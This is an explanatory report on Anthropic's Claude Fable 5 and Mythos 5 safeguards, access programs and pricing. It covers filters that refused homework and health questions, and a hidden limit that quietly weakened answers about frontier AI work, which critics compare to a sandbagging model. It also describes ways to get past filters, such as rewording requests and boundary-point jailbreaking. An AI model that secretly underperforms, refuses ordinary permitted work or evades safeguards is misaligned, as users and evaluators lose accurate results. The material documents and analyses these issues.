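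Many of the blocked questions had nothing to do with research. The Verge reported refusals of school-level questions, and the anonymous biologist complained that the filter blocked questions about undergraduate coursework and personal health. thezvi, who generally admires the model, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes one user's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task.

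### The update of 7 August

Anthropic narrowed the filter about two months after the launch. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

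| Kind of request | At launch | After 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Lab results, symptoms, biology lessons | Mostly sent to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 usually answers |
| Clinical questions from health professionals | Mostly sent to Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 answers more of them |
| Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Sent to Opus 4.8 | Sent to Opus 5 |

The remaining blocks mattered less with the new fallback model, Claude Opus 5, which was about as capable as Fable 5 overall, though Anthropic says it is weaker in biology. Anthropic treats both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2, so the thresholds do not show how much the two differ in biology.

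Total fallbacks fell by less than 85%, because the cybersecurity and other filters did not change that day. The effect on each product depends on what share of its fallbacks concerned biology. As a hypothetical example, the update would cut total fallbacks by 51% in a chat app where biology caused 60% of them, but by only 8.5% in a coding tool where it caused 10%. People who use Claude mainly for programming would probably have noticed little change.

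Anthropic's August figure covered all biology fallbacks, but in September the company described the improvement as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be right only if research questions, which stayed blocked, had been a small part of the total. So most of the people the filter interrupted at launch were probably asking about their health or homework. Some researchers may also have stopped trying, in which case their share of the total would understate their demand.

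Neither figure measures how many dangerous requests get through. A company could cut fallbacks by 85% by making its filter less sensitive, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the classifier became more accurate. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and research with dangerous uses. It didn't publish how often the classifier missed such requests, before or after the change, or any results from people trying to get around the new version. It had published both kinds of result for cybersecurity, though with the limits described earlier.

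A classifier also protects only the traffic it runs on. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed that the company's older bioweapons classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing a classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the gap. It ended before Fable 5 came out, so it isn't evidence of a fault in the new filter.

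### The objection about lost research

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the company was now turning away people who use AI to study cancer. According to Fortune (2026), he also said its models would become "a bit dumb" on the AI side of Alzheimer's research. He was therefore partly objecting to the separate limit on AI development. He argued that restricting these abilities to a small group slows scientific progress.

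The anonymous biologist was more worried about the example Anthropic was setting. If governments accept its warnings, they might require similar filters on every new model, or restrict existing biotechnology. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that anyone who wants such restrictions should have to prove the danger, and that outsiders cannot inspect the questions, answers or grading in Anthropic's main biology tests. The complaint about inspection is fair. Publishing a test on dangerous biology could help an attacker, so some secrecy is necessary, but independent scientists could review the material in private and publish their conclusions.

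Anthropic replies that it shares the goal, and calls biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. It says that without the broad filter, it would have had to delay the whole model for weeks or months. It also argues that good research is hard to separate from bad. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can describe a dangerous project in the same terms. The company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programs.

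In September, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to misuse its models, including for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. If so, the concern has some basis in real attempts. But a few cases chosen by the company cannot show how common such attempts are, or whether a narrower filter would also have caught them.

Anthropic's reply is much stronger for virology and molecular design than for the questions it unblocked in August. An explanation of a blood test gives an attacker nothing that a textbook would not, so the only justification for blocking it was speed. Answers to research questions could do real good or real harm, so Anthropic plans to give vetted scientists access instead of unblocking these questions in the public model.

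The biologist also argues that slow experiments limit progress in biology more than a shortage of intelligence does. If that is right, the filter has delayed fewer cures than its critics fear, and the model offers less to someone developing a weapon, who also has to do experiments.

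## Limits on copying the model and on building rival models

At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests that looked like work on frontier language models, and Anthropic did not tell users when this happened. Neyshabur's complaint about Alzheimer's research was partly about this limit. Fable 5 also had a filter against distillation, which Anthropic announced.

### Two safeguards that reports often confuse

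A developer who distills Fable 5 needs only its answers, to use as training data for another model. The limit on frontier development applied to developers who asked Fable 5 to help design or write the systems for training a new model. The data for that model may come from anywhere.

| | Distillation | Frontier model development |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Fable 5's answers, as training data | Fable 5's help with engineering |
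| Example | Collecting thousands of worked solutions | Designing a system that trains a model across many chips |
| Response at launch | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer, without a notice |
| Response after the reversal | The same | Opus 4.8 answers, with a notice |
| Where Anthropic disclosed it | Launch post and system card | System card only |

Launch coverage such as Axios's mentioned that distillation requests were handed to a weaker model. Later reports sometimes confused the two safeguards. WinBuzzer (2026), for example, linked the system card's remark about competing models to distillation, although Anthropic made that remark to justify the limit on building rival models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that this hidden limit switched people to a less capable model. Anthropic had ruled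 that out in the first system card, and users still got Fable 5, but with its abilities reduced.

### The limit as Anthropic first disclosed it

The disclosure was on page 13 of the system card. Willison (2026) quotes it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Anthropic gave three examples of what the limit covered: pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of a model's training), the infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

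It also named three methods for weakening the answers, without specifying which of them it was using:

- Prompt modification changes the text of a request, or adds instructions to it, before the model reads it.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations to push its behavior in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights, which the system can attach to the model for certain requests while the original weights stay as they are.

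Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It could affect a much larger share of those organizations' own traffic. If they made up 0.1% of customers and used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests. If they used it 20 times as much as average, the share would have been 1.5%.

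Anthropic did not mention this limit in its launch post. It listed the areas that the classifiers covered and promised to inform users of every fallback. This was literally true, since the hidden limit did not use a fallback, but a reader would naturally conclude that Fable 5 had no hidden restrictions. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the omission "quite misleading".

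### Anthropic's reasons for the limit

Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It had raised this concern in a February Risk Report and said it was still uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also slow developers who ignored the terms.

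After the protests began, Anthropic added a national security reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that makes the most of their performance, and that the safeguards keep adversaries from using Claude to catch up. This reason explains the restriction on chip design better than the one on pretraining pipelines. The blogger thezvi also reports that foreign adversaries were the main target, since account bans do little to stop them.

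Anthropic concluded in the same system card that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and thezvi saw some tension between that conclusion and the limit. The two can be reconciled, because Anthropic also reported that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, though by much less than a factor of two, and a rival could presumably gain a similar speed-up.

A bigger weakness is that the limit, as Anthropic described it, depended on what a request was about, not on how careful the developer was. A university group with good safety practices would have got the same weakened answers as a reckless company asking the same question.

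### Objections to the secrecy

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's work on machine learning without telling the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made a similar complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for hacking and biology, but asked why it had not done the same for AI research. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned".

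If Fable 5 writes training code that runs slowly, the researcher can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic weakened the answer. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about. The LessWrong post argues that complaints had helped Anthropic make its earlier classifiers more precise, and that a hidden limit could grow without anyone outside the company noticing.

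The limit affected AI safety researchers, among others, because much of their work, such as studying a model's internals or changing how it is trained, is close to frontier development. The post's author asked friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the limit, so they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. This uncertainty could do more damage than the limit itself. thezvi made the same argument, and thought a visible filter would be less disruptive even if it fired ten times as often.

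Critics also worried about the effect on outside evaluations, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Suppose a tester gives 100 AI research tasks to Fable 5, which would solve 60 without the hidden limit. If the limit applies to 30 of the tasks and halves the success rate on those, the model solves 51. The tester would publish 51% as the model's ability and couldn't tell that it was wrong. With visible fallbacks, testers can count the affected tasks and report results both ways, as Vals AI did with the science questions.

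In METR's pilot study, people used Fable 5 to make an AI training script run faster. If the limit had stayed hidden, METR could not have been sure that it was measuring the full model. Such errors are worse when assessing danger, because they make a model look less able to speed up AI development than it is.

### Whether the rule favored Anthropic

Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic had kept its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He said this would both advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power (Goldman). The system card supports the first part of his complaint: Anthropic says it used Mythos 5 extensively in its daily work.

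Howard proposed the reverse rule, under which the lab with the top model would agree not to use it for frontier research and everyone else would have access. He claimed that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but another lab could use the top model to build a better one. His rule would spread power more widely but probably not slow AI development much.

Ball feared that the policy would hurt the broader case for AI safety. He wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic's safety argument and its commercial interest both favored holding rivals back, so outsiders cannot tell from the policy which mattered more. In one part of the system card, Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which suggests a commercial motive.

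DeepLearning.AI, which publishes *Behold Mythos!*, objects to the limit even in its visible form. It compares Anthropic to a hypothetical Microsoft that stops developers from using Windows to write competing programs. The comparison is fair about competition, but it omits Anthropic's claim that the competing product could be dangerous.

Few people defended the policy in full. The LessWrong post set out the best case for it before arguing against it, and its author had not seen any Anthropic employee defend it publicly in the first 24 hours. The clearest defense of the restriction came from thezvi, who thought Anthropic had good reason, whether safety or business, to keep rivals from building frontier models with Fable 5. Customers who disliked the restriction could still use Opus 4.8. But thezvi called the secrecy a serious mistake.

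### The reversal and its cost

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. It told Wired that it had made the wrong tradeoff and apologized, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The service would now treat flagged requests the same way as those about hacking and biology.

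Anthropic's developer account then explained why the company had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let the company launch quickly with very few false positives. Switching to a visible safeguard would therefore block more requests from people doing harmless work, at least until the classifiers improved.

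Telling users when a request is blocked helps attackers. Suppose one rewording in 50 gets a forbidden request past the filter. If every block produces a notice, a program can keep trying rewordings until no notice appears, which takes about 50 attempts on average. Without notices, the attacker has to check each answer for subtle faults, perhaps by running expensive training code. UK AISI has published an automated method, boundary-point jailbreaking, that refines prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. According to the LessWrong post, this method can find universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. Because notices give attackers this signal, Anthropic has to block a wider range of requests to compensate.

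Commenters on the post disagreed about how well secrecy would have worked against a determined state. One expected Chinese developers to recognize the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that this would be hard for anyone who had never seen the full-strength answers. The second view seems more plausible when the weakening is subtle, although a well-funded lab could compare Fable 5's suggestions with those of other models or test them directly.

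The post also asks why Anthropic didn't hide its cybersecurity filter if secrecy is so effective. Anthropic's explanation does not cover this. One good reason not to hide it would be that a defender who asked Fable 5 to check code and got a deliberately poor answer might release the code believing it was safe.

Some of the extra false positives appeared quickly. One commenter was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The commenter thought the answer was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notification. Others tried to get around the filter by rewording their requests. thezvi quotes a researcher who said Fable 5 would help him study the internals of models if he kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve". He was probably at least partly joking, but a visible filter has to withstand this kind of rewording.

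The apology satisfied some critics more than others. Ball was disappointed that the episode had happened but thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing, according to thezvi. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Some users already had reason to be suspicious, because earlier in the year Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code in ways that developers said made it worse (Goldman).

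### What changed in the system card

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and listed the main changes at the front.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests | Fable 5 answers with reduced effectiveness | An Opus model answers, or the API refuses |
| Notice to the user | None | Yes |
| Estimated effect | About 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations | No figure; the "vast majority" of AI work should be unaffected |
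| Reason | Risk of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards | The same |

Anthropic had just told users to expect more false positives, and the old estimate no longer applied. Without a new one, outsiders could not tell how much wider the visible filter was.

Anthropic also removed a footnote from its assessment of whether Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. The footnote was about the alignment of models running under the hidden limit. The subject was awkward because Anthropic was assessing the risk that the model would secretly sabotage these companies while deliberately making the model less useful to them. The LessWrong post compares the limit to something safety researchers have long worried about, a model that seems to help while secretly holding back, except that here the company had arranged it.

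The revised assessment still counts the restriction as a protection. Anthropic reasons that rivals now have less incentive to use Fable 5 for important research, so the model would have fewer chances to undermine that research.

### Welfare concerns about the hidden version

Anthropic monitors its models for signs of distress because it is unsure whether they have experiences that matter morally. In the revised card, Anthropic kept an account of two such concerns about the hidden limit.

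Early prototypes of the limit made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in its reasoning, and the model showed apparent distress. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", a problem it had documented in Mythos Preview. It then tracked distress through the model's behavior and probes of its internal activations. With the version Anthropic launched, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did without the limit.

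The other concern was that the limit might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised several objections, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 preferred the visible replacement but still had some concerns, which Anthropic does not expect to resolve fully.

These interviews are hard to weigh because training shapes a model's statements about itself, and Mythos 5's included repeated requests that Anthropic not take its self-reports at face value. The reasoning failures are more straightforward evidence, and they suggest that it is difficult to weaken a model on one subject without disrupting it in other ways, though Anthropic seems to have fixed the worst of the problem before launch.

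### Distillation after the launch

Distillation is hard to detect from a single conversation, because a student and a company collecting training data can ask for the same worked math solution. A filter can catch unusual requests, such as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, but finding a large operation probably also requires looking for patterns across many requests and accounts.

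Lambert doubts that developers can stop such copying completely. He suspects that Chinese labs get much of the benefit by tricking models into revealing their reasoning, which he thinks is especially useful as training data. He also suspects that fully preventing this would make the models much less intelligent. He complains in Interconnects that Anthropic has published too little about the attacks for outsiders to check its claims.

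According to Interconnects, people in the AI industry and in Washington were already seriously discussing action against Chinese developers over distillation when Fable 5 came out. Lambert has little sympathy for such action if the labs are simply paying for answers and using the service as intended, even though the terms of service forbid distillation.

Fable 5.1's system card, published on 1 September, is little help in judging Anthropic's own filter against distillation. It has separate sections on how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harmful requests and withstand attacks, but no such section for distillation or frontier model development.

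## Who may use Mythos 5, and the objection to unequal access

At launch, Anthropic made exceptions to its filters on hacking and biology, but only for people and organizations it had chosen.

| Who | Cybersecurity filters | Biology and chemistry filters | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | On | On | Anyone could use Fable 5 |
| Project Glasswing partners | Lifted | On | Users of Mythos Preview could switch to Mythos 5 that day |
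| Selected biology researchers | On | Lifted | Planned for the following weeks |

Anthropic's launch post calls the researchers' version Mythos 5 in one part and Fable 5 without the biology safeguards in another. Under either name, none of these groups would get the model with both sets of filters off.

### How organizations got in

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself, while consulting the US government. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners from April, including the bank JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

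A week before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

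The government's role grew after the June suspension. On 26 June, the Commerce Department approved the return of Mythos 5 for just over 100 organizations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Glasswing had about 200 members by then. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access for the other partners, in the United States and abroad.

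Foreign organizations were still at a disadvantage in September, two months after the export controls ended. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 at launch to certain US organizations. According to tbreak, a company in the United Arab Emirates could buy Fable 5.1 but could not get Mythos 5.1.

### From invitations to applications

Anthropic had run the Cyber Verification Program, a separate scheme, since April. It relaxed the filters on Anthropic's Opus models for approved security professionals. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and the program approved that afternoon. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders in April.

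In August, Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5's work without access to the model. Business customers could have it scan their own code through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who receives only a patch cannot steer the model towards writing an exploit.

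The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and let security teams apply for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides the program into three tiers. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to all three after releasing it in November. The table is based on the program's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December.

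| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
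| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays | None |

An individual needs a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credit needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. Everyone in the program must also let Anthropic store their traffic, unless they already have an exemption.

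Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved into this tier and did not need new approval for the current models. The help page mentions no government role in the two lower tiers, so Anthropic presumably decides those applications alone.

Anthropic can reject an applicant for reasons other than its conduct. Anthropic said in October that it considers the legal environment an organization works in and the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion".

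The US government is a user as well as a reviewer. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency.

### The slower route for biologists

Scientists waited longer for access. In August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences program it was setting up with the US government. Other biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models for their professional work. In the same announcement, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but these did not give biologists access to Fable 5's help with drug development.

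The scheme, now called the Life Sciences Verification Program, was open only by invitation in September, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). By November researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but that page doesn't give detailed criteria like those security applicants get. Approval under the Cyber Verification Program doesn't help biologists, because it leaves the biology filters on.

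People who want Mythos 5.2 for general software or office work cannot get access to it, as TrustList points out in *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They lose little, since Fable 5.2 is the same model and its filters rarely affect such work.

### What defenders did with their head start

Anthropic argues that restricting Mythos 5 gives defenders time. On 2 June it predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If defenders get such a model first, they can fix flaws before attackers can easily find them. Fixes to widely used software also protect people who never get access to the model.

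For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank. The library's maintainers then fixed the flaw.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the company and some 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

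Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures up to 22 May show how much work remained after the model found something.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
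| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 had gone to maintainers unchecked, at their request. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write fixes fast enough.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the program "a fantastic PR move". He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest it was somewhat better at finding them and far better at exploiting them.

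In May, Anthropic had a reasonable explanation for both the low number of patches and the secrecy. Researchers conventionally give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the program was only half that old. But VulnCheck later counted only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger as marked fixed, which makes the low number of patches harder to explain by timing.

By October, Glasswing partners had reported 129,000 verified flaws, according to the commentary *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), which warns against confusing verified flaws with fixed ones. Anthropic (2026) admitted that month that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company launched free security scans for open-source projects and a program that sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure.

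Defenders therefore did get a head start, but they used much of it to find flaws that nobody had time to fix. It was also short, because by late July, less than four months after Glasswing began, anyone could buy Claude Opus 5, which nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, though it had its own filters.

### The "permanent underclass"

On the night of the launch, an unnamed X user wrote that the "permanent underclass everyone keeps tweeting about" now had a start date, 23 June. As the post implies, people were already using the phrase for a future in which those who can't get the best AI fall behind for good. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* brought the phrase into the argument over Fable 5.

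Anthropic planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions on that date and charge for it separately, so the post was about price. Gizmodo connects the post to a similar resentment of Glasswing, which some people saw as a preview of a world where only very rich organizations get the strongest models. The article doesn't name these critics or report any alternative they proposed.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* concludes that the divide between "haves and have-nots in cybersecurity just widened" because Mythos 5 required both approval and a lot of money. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same price per token at launch, so the high cost comes from heavy use.

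A stronger objection to the split than the one on X is that it favors organizations that are already large, because Anthropic picked partners partly by how much damage an attack on them could do. These partners can use the model to secure their systems and train their staff while everyone else waits. If each new model comes out in restricted form first, the people outside will always be behind, even if every restriction is temporary.

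The organizations left out may also be the ones that most need help. CyberScoop reports that three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, say organizations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but that doesn't help with flaws in software that no Glasswing partner has looked at.

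Critics can also object to who decides on access. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, and also decides which other security companies may build products on the model. As of early December, it was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions. The US government showed in June that it could cut off every foreign user overnight, and those users cannot vote in American elections. claudenews considers Anthropic's role as arbiter unavoidable but says it is "still a lot of discretion".

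Anthropic suggested a partial remedy in April, when it wrote that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for this kind of work in the medium term. Such a body could decide who is trusted in Anthropic's place, although it would still have to turn some people away. Since then, Anthropic has moved towards closer reviews with the US government instead.

Gizmodo suggests another reason for the restrictions, that Anthropic was short of computing power. That could explain why Anthropic removed Fable 5 from subscriptions, but not why Mythos 5 stayed restricted after 9 June, because the two are the same model and Anthropic was already selling Fable 5 to everyone.

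### How large the gap was

Anthropic would reply to the charge of inequality that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback and performed like Mythos 5. That is good evidence about the typical user, but it can hide a small group that the filters block constantly. Suppose security specialists and biologists account for 40 of every 1,000 sessions and always hit a filter, while the other 960 sessions hit one 1% of the time. The overall fallback rate would still be just under 5%.

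The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was negligible for most programmers but large for people who write exploits to test defenses. Fable 5 passed that work to Opus 4.8, which succeeded only a tenth as often as Mythos 5 in the Firefox test. The filters blocked biologists most often, but each block made less difference to their results, at least on short questions.

Independent security researchers could not apply for Mythos until October. They can now use it to check whether a flaw is real, but writing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. People outside the United States can probably apply too, since the program accepts passports and national identity cards. It is unclear how many foreign organizations have gained access, and Anthropic said in October that it was still working with the US government to make more eligible.

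By November, approval mattered more than which model a person got. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein design test, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. On a hacking test, it scored 67.6% to Mythos 5.2's 76.3%. But users need approval for Opus 5.5's advanced hacking abilities, just as they do for Mythos 5.2, so an unapproved researcher can't use either for advanced hacking work.

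The word "permanent" doesn't fit the record so far. Access went from about 50 organizations in April to about 200 in early June, and individuals could apply four months later. Anthropic also said in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of those. The complaint about discretion has held up better, because Anthropic still makes the decisions in the wider program, along with the US government in the top tier.

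### Open-weight models as a partial answer

The most obvious alternative for people whom Anthropic turns away is a model whose developer has published its weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model without asking for approval, and no company or government can switch off a copy once someone has downloaded it.

The open Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, which suggests that an excluded researcher can do a fair amount of routine security work with an open model. This result is little evidence about harder work, since even Anthropic's smallest model could write the exploit in that report.

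The case for the split also weakens as open models improve. Anthropic predicted that rival Mythos-class models would arrive in six to 12 months, which means between December 2026 and June 2027. If some of those have open weights, researchers excluded from Mythos 5 will no longer need Anthropic's permission, but attackers will have the same model. They will be able to remove any filter, and nobody will be monitoring how they use it.

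## Price, subscriptions, cloud access and data retention

Users did not need Anthropic's approval to use Fable 5. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 but less than half as much as Mythos Preview. According to Forkast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost less, at $5 for input and $30 for output, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Flash cost about a seventieth as much as Fable 5 for input.

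### What a long session costs

At every step, an agent sends the model the whole conversation again, including the files and test results it has already read. If the conversation averages 200,000 tokens, 100 steps add up to 20 million tokens of input, most of it repeated. Anthropic therefore caches the processed text temporarily and charges less for reading it again. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), dated 31 August, lists cache reads at $1 per million tokens for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1. The two models' other prices are the same.

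Suppose an agent reads 20 million tokens from the cache, takes in 0.5 million new input tokens and writes 0.2 million output tokens.

| Model | Cache reads | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $20 | $5 | $10 | $35 |
| Fable 5.1 | $5 | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| Fable 5.2 | $4 | $4 | $8 | $16 |
| Opus 5 | $10 | $2.50 | $5 | $17.50 |

These totals leave out the cost of writing to the cache. On Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $12.50 per million tokens to cache text for five minutes and $20 to cache it for an hour. Caching all of the new input for five minutes, at $12.50 instead of the usual $10, would add $1.25 to either total.

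The session costs 43% less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, close to Anthropic's upper estimate of 45% for highly agentic work. Anthropic estimates a saving of about 25% for typical workloads, because cache reads make up less of the bill.

Fable 5.1's normal token prices are twice Opus 5's, but it also costs only $2.50 more in this example because Opus 5's cache reads still cost $0.50 per million. In November, Anthropic lowered the main prices too, to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, so the session costs less on that model than on Opus 5. These comparisons assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, although the actual numbers differ.

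### Cost per task

A model with a high price per token can still cost less to use if it needs fewer tokens or fails less often. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 was more token-efficient than its earlier models. In September it published charts in which Fable 5.1 at low or medium effort matched or beat Fable 5 at a much lower cost per task. TechSpot concluded that the company was betting that businesses would judge the model by the cost of finishing a difficult assignment.

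FrontierCode's pass rates give a rough idea of when Fable 5's higher price is worth paying. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus 4.8 and $2 with Fable 5. On the 50 hardest tasks, where Opus 4.8 passed 14.5% and Fable 5 passed 30.2%, each successful solution would cost about $6.90 with Opus 4.8 and $6.60 with Fable 5. On the 100 hardest, the figures would be $2.70 and $4.10. Fable 5 would save money only on the hardest problems, unless failed attempts also waste a lot of developer time.

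Artificial Analysis measures the average cost of a task on its Intelligence Index. These are its September results.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.76 |
| Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | $2.72 |
| Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.34 |
| Fable 5, max | 62 | $3.14 |

At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though its cache reads were 75% cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and the extra tokens cost more than the $1.40 per task that the price cut saved. Anthropic's estimate of a 25% saving is consistent with this, because Anthropic compared the cost of the same workloads at default effort.

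Fable 5 was hard to justify on cost once the equally capable Opus 5 came out in late July. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) puts Opus 5's cost per task 26% lower than Fable 5's. On long office tasks, Opus 5 cost $17.79 per task and Fable 5 cost $22.30, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, Anthropic was recommending that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

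The price gap was much wider at the cheap end of the market. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on an index of strategy and operations work, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03 and scored 12 points lower. A consultant preparing one important report would probably pay the extra $3.45, but a company running a million such tasks would pay about $3.5 million more.

### The changing subscription terms

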